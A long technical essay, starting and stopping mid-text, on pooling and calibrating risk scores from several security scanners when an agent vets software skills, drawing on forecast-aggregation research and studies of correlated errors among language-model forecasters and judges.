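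corrected probability = b + s × (m − b), where s = 1 + ¼ avg((p − q)²) / variance of m

The factor s is above 1 whenever the forecasters disagree, so the correction moves m away from the base rate. The correction is larger when they disagree more relative to how much their mean varies.

The two calibrated forecasters from earlier had a mean forecast of 11.5% for a flagged skill, when the right figure was 21%. For them, s is exactly 2, and 2% + 2 × (11.5% − 2%) = 21%.

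The proof concerns averages over many skills, so it doesn't establish that 7.3% is too low for skill 1. It also assumes calibrated inputs. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that real forecasts are rarely ideal, and that averaging tends to widen the stated uncertainty, which helps when the individual forecasters are overconfident. An agent that skips recalibration and averages the scores of several overconfident producers may do better than the theorem suggests, because the averaging partly offsets their overconfidence.

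Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy was the beta-transformed linear pool:

pooled probability = F(linear pool; α, β)

F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a shape set by α and β. The agent chooses α and β to fit past outcomes. If both are 1, the linear pool doesn't change. With α = 2 and β = 10, the curve leaves a probability of 2% almost unchanged but raises 7.3% to 18.8%. With α = β = 2, it lowers 7.3% to 1.5%. The method assumes that the linear pool contains everything useful in the individual probabilities, so two skills with the same mean always get the same final probability.

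### Extremizing and its reference point

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a reference point to make up for the information lost in averaging. It can be done on either scale:

new probability = r + d × (pooled probability − r)

new log-odds = R + d × (pooled log-odds − R)

Here r is the reference point, R is its log-odds and d is a factor above 1. If about half of all events happen, the base rate and the middle of the scale are both near 50%, so either can serve as the reference point, but for rare events the two are far apart. The table starts from the linear pool and uses d = √3, or about 1.73, a value that recurs in the research.

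| Reference point | Scale | Skill 1 (from 7.3%) | Skill 2 (from 3.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% base rate | Probability | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| 2% base rate | Log-odds | 17.3% | 4.6% |
| 50% | Log-odds | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Stretching the pooled probability away from 50% puts skill 1 below the base rate, even though A and B both found evidence against it and C found nothing in its favour. Stretching keeps the skills in the same order, but it lowers every pooled probability that is already below 50%, including nearly all of those for malicious skills.

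According to Peng and colleagues, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons in 2014 for extremizing. The first is that the probability scale compresses forecasts. Errors near 0% or 100% can go in only one direction, so they push forecasts towards the middle, and stretching away from 50% can reverse this. The second is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to the base rate they started from, which calls for stretching away from that rate. Recalibration should already have removed the compression from the agent's three probabilities, so the base rate is the better reference point here.

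Published formulas don't always make the reference point explicit. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) credit Baron and colleagues with a formula that multiplies the mean log-odds by d. The formula contains no base rate, so it stretches away from 50%. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues, who published an extremizing method in 2014, got good results on real data by giving the forecasters' evidence a total weight of 2. He writes their rule with the base rate as the reference point. Peng and colleagues describe the original as a simple logit model with a single parameter, which suggests that it stretched away from 50%. For skill 1, doubling the distance of the mean log-odds from the base rate gives 14.5%, while doubling its distance from 50% gives 0.35%.

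*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) proves how much some pooling rules are guaranteed to reduce expected squared error, compared with always stating the base rate. It expresses each guarantee as a share of the reduction available to someone who could see all the experts' evidence. With three experts, believing one at random achieves at least 33%, averaging achieves at least 52%, and averaging and then moving the average further from the base rate achieves at least 60%. No rule can guarantee more than 56% without knowing the base rate.

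The factor in this guarantee grows with the number of experts, from 1.29 for two and 1.42 for three toward a limit of √3. With three producers, the agent would get 9.5% for skill 1 and 3.8% for skill 2, not the 11.1% and 4.2% in the table. The factor is a compromise for an agent that doesn't know how the producers' evidence overlaps. No stretching would be needed if their evidence were identical, and much more could be needed if it were fully separate.

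Neyman and Roughgarden assume that each expert's forecast correctly reflects that expert's evidence, and that extra evidence has diminishing returns. Their counterexample shows why they need the second assumption. Two experts each see one random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Both experts say 50%, although their bits together determine the answer, and no pooling rule can recover it from their forecasts. A malicious skill could work similarly, with one file that collects passwords and another that uploads whatever it receives. Scanners that each see only one file might find nothing unusual, and the pooled probability would then be low.

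### Tests on forecasting questions

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater tested several ways of combining forecasts from language models. They ran a forecasting agent ten times on each question, and each run searched the news independently and returned a probability. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world events.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
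| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that rereads the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that also runs new searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then Platt scaling with a fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Mean, then Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Mean, then isotonic regression fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Mean, then isotonic regression fitted on another benchmark | 0.1134 |

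The mean and median were almost equal, and both beat a single run. The supervisor, another language model, did worse than the plain mean when it only reread the forecasts and their reasoning, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it identified what the forecasts disagreed about and searched for the answer. It replaced the mean only when its confidence in the revision was high. An agent with conflicting scanner reports could similarly open the file that one scanner flagged and check the disputed command.

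Platt scaling gave the largest improvement. Alur and colleagues took its factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, whose method stretches probabilities away from a known base rate, with a factor of about 1.62 for ten experts. Alur and colleagues instead multiplied log-odds by √3, which moves forecasts away from 50%. This probably worked because their language models' forecasts were too close to 50%, for instance 60% when 85% would have been right. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The result is good evidence for correcting this bias, but Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee doesn't cover the correction.

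Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one. They arranged 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups. The members of each group had answered at least 1,000 questions in common, counting the parts of compound questions separately. They learned weights on about half of these questions and tested them on the rest. In each group they identified the best single forecaster on the test half, then formed pairs from the weaker ones, for a total of 1,121 pairs across the groups.

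| Pooling rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best single forecaster | Pairs that matched or beat both of their own members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Learned weights helped much more than in the research that Wang and colleagues reviewed. These weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. A control experiment indicated that recalibrating the individual forecasters could not generally explain the gains. However, the random split may have made the learned rules look better than they were. It could put "rain in both cities" in the training half and "rain in city A but not in city B" in the test half, although the same weather decides both.

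With learned linear pooling, 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one pair that matched or beat the best forecaster. That share is higher than 28.1%, but achieving it requires picking the successful pair after seeing the test results. Larger pools added little, as the number of groups with a successful pool rose to 12 with three forecasters and fell back to 11 with four and with five.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found even less benefit from pooling. While 30 Kickstarter campaigns were still running, language models and people predicted which would raise the most money. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and the projects were ranked by how many comparisons they won. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. Combining it with another strong model gave 0.77, which was not a significant improvement.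 Combining it with the best human gave 0.67, and every larger ensemble also did worse than the best model alone.

The comparison favours the single model because nobody knew which one was best until the campaigns ended. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated only about 0.54 with those from the first test. An agent that picked one producer from 30 outcomes could easily pick the wrong one. The study combined rankings, so it provides little evidence about how to combine probabilities. It does show that adding weak forecasters to a strong one can make the combined forecast worse, as happens when the agent averages producer C's 2.0% with the others.

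### Calibrating before or after pooling

Averaging the raw scores and then recalibrating the average takes less work, since the agent needs only one map. But averaging can remove differences between skills that no map can restore. Skill 2's raw scores average 0.39 after rescaling, and so would those of another skill that got 0.80 from A, 35 from B and 0.2 from C. If C's scores never carry any information, the other skill is more dangerous, because A's 0.80 is a warning and its 0.10 for Skill 2 is not. A map fitted to the average has to give both skills the same probability.

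The agent should recalibrate each producer's scores separately before pooling them. If it uses a linear pool, it should also recalibrate the result, because averaging calibrated probabilities gives a result too close to the base rate. It should fit this second recalibration to outcomes it didn't use for the first, or chance patterns from those outcomes will carry over. When there is little data, moving the pooled probability away from the base rate by a fixed factor may be safer than fitting a curve.

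The agent can correct for a new marketplace's base rate before or after pooling. The order doesn't affect the result with the log-odds mean, but it makes a small difference with the linear pool. For example, if the base rate falls to 0.5%, the linear pool gives skill 1 a probability of 1.95% when the agent corrects each probability first and 1.89% when it corrects the pooled figure.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, adjust language-model judges before combining their scores. They use "calibration" to mean making the combined score less sensitive to surface features such as length and formatting, not turning scores into probabilities. They rewrite some of the texts, aiming to change only these features, then have the same judges score both versions and record how the scores shift. The method dampens the scoring patterns that the rewrites affected most and gives more weight to judges whose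 scores moved less. Measuring the shifts requires no correct answers, although Shin and Sala used some to choose the rewrites and settings.

The tests covered 12 datasets, with panels of 11 or 20 judges. The average error in predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews was 1.09 for a plain mean, 0.69 for the best existing method and 0.51 for the new method. On a dataset of online comments, an existing method was slightly more accurate than the new one (74.7% against 73.9%). Dampening the scores before combining them helped a lot on Yelp, but on three datasets the tuning procedure set the dampening to zero, and on two others strong dampening made the results worse.

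An agent could use the test without the rest of the method. It could polish a skill's description, leave the code unchanged and submit both the original and the polished version to every producer. If several producers give the polished version a lower risk score, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker can polish a description too.

### From forecasting questions to rare attacks

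None of these four studies tested rare security events. The proof that averaging makes calibrated forecasts underconfident holds at any base rate, but the measured gains and the best settings may not apply to such events.

The clearest risk is using a correction factor tuned on questions where 50% is a sensible starting point. Applied to skill 1, it makes scores that should be a warning look reassuring, and the mistake would barely change the Brier score. If the right probability for skills like skill 1 is 7.3% and the agent gives 1.2%, the Brier score on those skills rises by about 0.004. If only 15 in 10,000 skills have this combination of scores, the overall Brier score rises by less than 0.00001. An agent testing a pooling rule should therefore check the skills with high pooled probabilities separately.

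Learned weights also need more data when bad outcomes are rare. Some of Peng and colleagues' groups had only about 500 questions for training. At a 2% base rate, 500 skills would include about ten malicious ones, too few to estimate reliable weights for several producers. Attackers can also change a skill until a public scanner passes it. Weights learned on malware may therefore become invalid sooner than weights learned on weather questions, because the weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

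Pooling scanners may add more than pooling different runs of one language model, because those runs probably share much of their knowledge and many of their tendencies. Scanners that inspect different parts of a skill may have evidence that overlaps less, and the right answer would then be closer to the Bayesian product than to an average. This could change the decision for skill 2, because the losses in the example put the break-even point between 3.3% and 5.8%.

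The agent can use its own record to check which rule is more accurate. Suppose it finds 15 past skills with the same three scores as skill 1. If the product's 32.9% is right, there is about a 78% chance that at least four of them were malicious. If the linear pool's 7.3% is right, the chance is about 2%. Fifteen skills are too few to distinguish 7.3% from 11%, but they are often enough to show whether the producers' evidence is nearly independent or mostly overlaps.

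## When producers are not independent

The Bayesian product gave skill 1 a 32.9% probability of being malicious because it treats each producer's score as separate evidence. Suppose producer B simply derives its score from A's. B's 35 would then add nothing to A's 0.80, and the right probability would be 14.0%, the figure for A alone.

The agent can't discover this by checking each producer's record separately. Suppose B gives a 35 to 9 in 14 of the skills that A scores at 0.80 and to 1 in 14 of all the others, without examining any of them. A gives 0.80 to 40% of malicious skills and 5% of benign ones, so B ends up giving a 35 to 30% of malicious skills and 10% of benign ones. Those are exactly the rates in the agent's record. B's likelihood ratio of 3 is correct for an agent that has only B's score, but it falls to 1 for an agent that already has A's. The general rule is:

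odds after both scores = base-rate odds × ratio for A's score × ratio for B's score among skills with that score from A

The agent would block skill 1 at either 14.0% or 32.9%. But if B copies A, skill 2 falls from 5.8% to 2.0%, which is below the break-even point for blocking, so the agent would no longer block it.

### Separate companies and separate evidence

The Bayesian product requires scores to be conditionally independent, meaning statistically independent given the truth. Organisational independence, meaning different owners and staff, doesn't guarantee this, because two rival companies can buy the same list of malicious domains. It isn't necessary either, because two teams in one company can examine unrelated evidence. Agreement alone doesn't prove that scores are dependent, because two good scanners will correctly flag many of the same malicious skills.

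Dependence can arise in several ways:

- Producers share a data feed. If a list of malicious domains wrongly includes a harmless one, every scanner that uses the list may flag the same harmless skills.
- One producer copies another's verdict. *The copier line*, a post about AI forecasting, describes a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received, so it may mostly have repeated them.
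- Producers use the same underlying language model, possibly with different prompts and brand names.
- One producer's output is another's input, as VirusTotal's report is for ClawHub's final verdict. An agent that counted one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines, VirusTotal itself and ClawHub as three sources could count a single detection three times.

Producers with separate data and methods can still make the same mistakes on hard cases, such as penetration-testing kits.

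### The effective number of sources

Suppose an agent averages n producers whose errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The sum of the errors contains n variances of v and n(n−1) covariances of rv. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average error = (v/n) × (1 + (n−1)r)

With m independent producers the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

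m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Averaging scores from ten producers with an error correlation of r = 0.5 reduces error variance only as much as averaging scores from 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent producers. Adding more producers with the same correlation can never raise this effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

The formula assumes equal weights and errors of equal variance, a condition that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also states. The correlations don't all have to be equal, because only their mean affects the variance of a plain average. But if they differ, unequal weights may do better. The formula also doesn't account for constant bias. If all ten producers overstate every risk by five percentage points, their average does too, however low the correlation.

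### Shared errors among language models

Several studies applied this formula to panels of language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

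| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent models. Better voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence. Some of these shared errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

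Using models from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more accurate panel. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. The formula also fits a mixed panel poorly, because the weaker models' errors have larger variance.

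Forecasting studies define errors differently, as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so errors can be correlated even when no model has made a mistake. For example, three forecasters who all correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro suggests that similar training data, tuning methods and architectures may be responsible, but the shared outcomes may also contribute.

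Forecasts can also correlate because they are accurate. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues, which found that more accurate language-model forecasts were also more correlated with people's combined forecasts. High correlation between two producers' scores reduces how much the second score adds, but it is not in itself a reason to distrust either one.

### When a weaker producer adds more

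Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested which models to combine when an agent is limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

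Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of Grok 4's contribution is uncertain.

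They explain the result with an identity for squared errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

Disagreement among producers helps only if it increases the spread of their scores by more than it increases their average error. A producer that issues random scores increases the spread, but it usually increases the average error by more.

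Lenders face the same trade-off between accuracy and independence when they add a second scorecard. Suppose a producer has an AUC of 0.80, and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread among malicious and benign skills. Adding a second producer with an AUC of 0.70 raises the combined AUC to 0.84 if the two producers' scores are uncorrelated within each group. A more accurate second producer, with an AUC of 0.78, leaves the combined AUC at about 0.80 if its scores have a within-group correlation of 0.8 with the first producer's. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly shows that choosing the most accurate language models is the best strategy if their errors are independent, but can fail if they are correlated.

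### Detecting dependence

If the agent has recorded outcomes, it can check how often two producers make the same mistake. Of the 9,800 benign skills in its record, about 49 should have both a 0.80 from A and a 35 from B if the two producers are independent given the truth, and about 315 should if B copies A as described above. Benign skills are plentiful, so the agent doesn't need many malicious ones to notice the difference.

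Kohli used a permutation test to check whether hard items alone could explain the shared errors. The test shuffles each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any other link between the models, and then recalculates the correlation. The shuffled errors had a mean correlation of 0.06, far below the observed 0.39. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so the test can't rule out that the shared errors came from items that are hard only for language models.

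Without outcomes, the agent can still use the base rate to limit how much agreement malice could explain. If two producers are independent given the truth, and b is the base rate, then:

joint flags above chance = b(1−b) × (A's hit rate − A's false alarm rate) × (B's hit rate − B's false alarm rate)

Each bracket is at most 1, so at a 2% base rate the excess can't be more than 1.96% of skills, or 196 in 10,000. In the example, A scores 570 skills at 0.80 and B scores 1,040 at 35. About 59 skills would get both scores by chance, but about 366 do if B copies A. That excess of 307 is too large for malice to explain, so the agent can reject independence without knowing any outcomes. The test misses weaker dependence, and it can give a false alarm if the base rate is higher than the agent thinks.

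To check whether B copies A, the agent could use a harmless skill that A usually misjudges. It would submit the skill to B, then to A, and then to B again. If B's score rises only after A publishes its score, B probably copies it. The agent can also ask producers what data and models they use. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), which concerns robots that work with people, discusses methods that track where information comes from so that shared information counts only once. Tracking can reveal a common source, but it can't prove that two sources are statistically independent.

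### Allowing for dependence

The simplest correction is to group related producers and give each group one vote. Suppose three of ten producers use the same feed and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while all other pairs are uncorrelated. A plain average of the ten is equivalent to 6.5 independent producers. If the agent averages the three and then counts the result as one of eight votes, the equivalent rises to 8.1. *SynthAVE* supports grouping by model family, since a new prompt for the same model added little compared with a new family.

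If the agent can't form clear groups, it can discount the evidence:

pooled log-odds = base-rate log-odds + d × (sum of the log likelihood ratios), where d = 1 / (1 + (n−1)r)

This formula gives the Bayesian product when r = 0 and the log-odds mean when r = 1, provided all the probabilities start from the same base rate. It is exact if the producers' scores are normally distributed, equally informative and equally correlated within each group of skills.

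The formula can discount too much when the producers differ in quality. With r = 0.5, d is also 0.5, and skill 1 gets 9.1%, less than the 14.0% that A's score alone supports. Counting all of A's evidence and half of B's would give 22.0%. The right discount for B depends on how much information B's score adds to A's, which the agent has to learn from their joint record.

With enough outcomes, the agent could estimate a likelihood ratio for each combination of scores directly, but many combinations will be rare. A copula needs less data because it assumes a shape for the dependence. It is a function that describes how the percentiles of two scores go together, separately from how each score is distributed. An agent would fit one copula to malicious skills and another to benign ones, then calculate:

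joint likelihood ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B × (copula density among malicious skills / copula density among benign skills)

The last factor is 1 if the scores are independent given the truth. The choice of copula matters most for extreme scores. If two scores have a Kendall rank correlation of 0.5, the Gumbel copula implies that when one is extremely high, the other is too about 59% of the time. Under the Gaussian copula, this share falls towards zero as the scores become more extreme. An agent may have very few malicious skills with such scores to help it choose between the two copulas.

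Modelling dependence doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (Aich, Hewage and Murshed, 2025) combines two scores for the risk of dying from breast cancer within five years. The clinical score had an AUC of 0.783 and the gene-expression score 0.721. The combined score didn't improve on the clinical one, although patients with high scores on both had the worst survival. The paper fits one copula to all the patients, so it describes how the scores are related overall, not how they are related within each outcome group.

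Dependence also affects how certain the agent can be about a combined score. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) tested two models on the same 300 loan records and multiplied their compliance scores to get 0.827. The errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.712 because both came from the same test sample. The 95% interval for the product was 0.787–0.867, but assuming independence narrowed it to 0.796–0.857.

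If the required score is 0.79, the case passes with the narrow interval but is undecided with the correct one. At most other thresholds, both intervals give the same verdict. An agent that estimates several producers' likelihood ratios from the same 200 malicious skills has a similar problem, because an unusual sample can distort all the ratios at once.

### Rules with worst-case guarantees

An agent that doesn't know how its producers are related can choose the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measured a rule's regret, or how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how the pieces are related. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, later found a simple formula that adds two experts' log-odds and multiplies the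 sum by a constant.

| Relation between two experts | Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Always say 50% | 0.25 |
| One knows everything the other knows | Simple average | 0.0625 |
| One knows everything the other knows | Give more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% | 0.0225 |
| Independent given the truth | Use the mean forecast as the base rate, then apply Bayes' rule | 0.0260 |
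| Independent given the truth | Multiply the summed log-odds by a constant | Just under 0.0226 |

No rule can improve on the first row, because two clues that are useless separately can together determine the answer, as in Neyman and Roughgarden's example of two random bits. The second row's worst case pairs an expert who knows nothing and says 50% with one who knows the answer, so their average is always 25 percentage points from the truth.

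These guarantees hold for every base rate, which makes them weak for rare events. An agent that knows the base rate is 2% and always forecasts 2% has a regret of at most 0.0196, lower than any figure in the table. The rules can also do badly in the running example. Producer C's 2.0% contains no evidence, but the rule that favours forecasts near 0% treats it as a confident forecast, so pooling it with A's 14.0% gives 3.7%. If A and B are independent, the rule that guesses the base rate combines their scores into 8.3% instead of 32.9%, because it guesses a base rate of 9.9%.

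De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a case closer to the agent's, in which the decision-maker knows the base rate and how reliable each source is, but not how the sources are related. With two possible states and two actions, the strategy with the best worst-case result is to follow only the best source.

In one example, half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Coughing occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, so treating everyone who coughs is worth 8.5 per patient on average. Fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases, so treating everyone with a fever is worth 6.5. If the relation between the two symptoms is unknown, no rule that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5.

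Suppose the agent treats A's 0.80 and B's 35 as warnings and ignores all other differences between scores. Blocking on A's warning alone gives an average loss of 0.289 per skill, compared with 0.378 for B's. The robust strategy is therefore to follow A, blocking skill 1 and allowing skill 2. This protects the agent if B copies A, but it discards B's evidence if B is independent. An agent with a joint record can often rule out the worst cases and use some of that evidence.

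When the agent has more than two actions, the robust strategy can use several producers. For example, an agent that can allow, sandbox or block a skill might rely on one producer to choose between allowing and sandboxing, and on another to choose between sandboxing and blocking.

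## Weighting producers by their track record

An agent that knows how past skills turned out can give more weight to the producers that did well. When few skills are malicious, the share of correct verdicts is a misleading measure of how well a producer did. In the running example, a producer that labels every skill safe is right 98% of the time. Treating A's 0.80 as a warning and everything else as safe is right only 93.9% of the time, because A gives that score to 5% of the benign skills. But acting on A's warnings cuts the average loss per skill from 0.40 to 0.289, because a missed malicious skill adds 20 times as much loss as a benign skill blocked by mistake.

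### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A better measure would reward producers for stating the probability they believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that probability, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

The Brier score is strictly proper. If a producer believes that a skill is malicious with probability p but reports q, its expected loss is:

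p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If a producer estimates 14%, its expected loss under that estimate is 0.120 if it reports 14%, 0.140 if it reports 0% and 0.556 if it reports 80%.

If the loss were the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, honest reporting would no longer generally minimize a producer's expected loss. A producer that believes the risk is p and reports q would have an expected loss of p + q(1−2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below 50%. The same producer would do best to report 0%, as would every producer that thinks a skill is probably safe.

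A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in producers that want a good score. A security firm may earn more from alarming its customers than from scoring well with one agent. And if the agent keeps only the top scorer, a producer that expects to finish second has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for weighting human experts that analysts have used on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes. It works as follows:

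1. Each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
2. These values divide the range into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst finds the share of true answers that fell in each bin.
3. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much.
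4. The information score I is higher when the expert's bins are narrow compared with the full range of plausible answers.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the same product.

With N seed questions, target shares pₖ, observed shares sₖ, and rₖ for the share of the full range that bin k covers, the two scores are:

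C = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

I = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Suppose two experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, giving three cut points for each answer. The first expert gives wide ranges, with cut points 40 apart, such as 10, 50 and 90. The true answers fall into the four resulting bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.04. The second expert gives narrow ranges, with cut points such as 40, 50 and 60. The counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a calibration score of 0.002 and an information score of 1.15. The vague expert gets about 15 times the weight of the overconfident one.

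Small differences in the calibration score C mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who give identical 90% ranges on ten questions. Four of the first expert's medians are exactly right, but this moves answers between bins and lowers C from 0.83 to 0.39.

The method was made for continuous quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a skill is malicious. Hanea and Nane note that a version for discrete events exists, but that few people have used it and it needs many more seed questions. An agent's seed questions would use skills whose status the agent knows and the producers don't. A small random draw of skills would rarely include malicious ones, so the agent would have to add some and correct for the changed base rate.

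### The dispute over out-of-sample gains

Cooke and Goossens compared the method with equal weights in 45 early studies, and it did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged it by its own metric, on the same questions that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen asked how the method performs on other questions, and whether it gives experts a reason to report honestly on each question.

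Testing whether performance weights do better than equal weights is hard because the quantities experts are hired to estimate are rarely observed later. Researchers therefore hold back some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, and test the weights on those. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but found none when they extended it to 40.

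Cooke objects that holding back one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The two deserve equal weight. But if one tail is held back, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Holding back a head lowers the pool's chance of heads by the same amount. The bias is real, but it arises because one answer can change the weights that much, which is also a weakness in actual use.

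Colson and Cooke instead set weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Forecasts pooled with performance weights were somewhat less well calibrated than those pooled with equal weights (average scores of 0.43 and 0.54), but more informative.

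I think this is good evidence that the weights carry over to new questions of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that they improve decisions, because the winner is still the method with the highest product of calibration and information, and someone who cares more about calibration could prefer equal weights. Cooke also co-wrote both papers.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated eight experts with 20 seed variables and used a different measure, a proper score for the stated percentiles. Weights without the optimised cut-off reduced the loss on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the loss fell only slightly or not at all.

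Calleo also shows that calibrated experts can score poorly when seed questions share a cause. If political violence surges worldwide, an expert who didn't expect it can be wrong about eight regions at once. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three real studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figure depends on how one models the dependence. An agent would have the same problem with ten malicious skills from one campaign.

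### Hedge

Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, updates the weights after every outcome. All producers start with equal weights, and the agent averages their probabilities using those weights. When it learns the outcome, it makes this change for each producer and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose A and B each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.5 and the loss is the Brier loss. A's probability that skill 1 is malicious is 14.0%, and B's is 5.8%. If the skill is malicious, A's loss is 0.740 and B's is 0.887. The update multiplies their weights by 0.691 and 0.642, and after rescaling A has a weight of 0.518 and B has 0.482. If the skill is harmless, A ends with a weight of 0.498 and B with 0.502.

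Hedge's guarantee concerns regret, which is the agent's total loss minus that of the producer that turns out best. For N producers, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1:

regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

The proof follows the sum of the weights before rescaling, starting from 1:

1. The final sum is at least the best producer's own weight, exp(−η × its total loss)/N.
2. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η × (the weighted average loss) − η²/8.
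3. Adding up the rounds and comparing the result with step 1 gives the bound.

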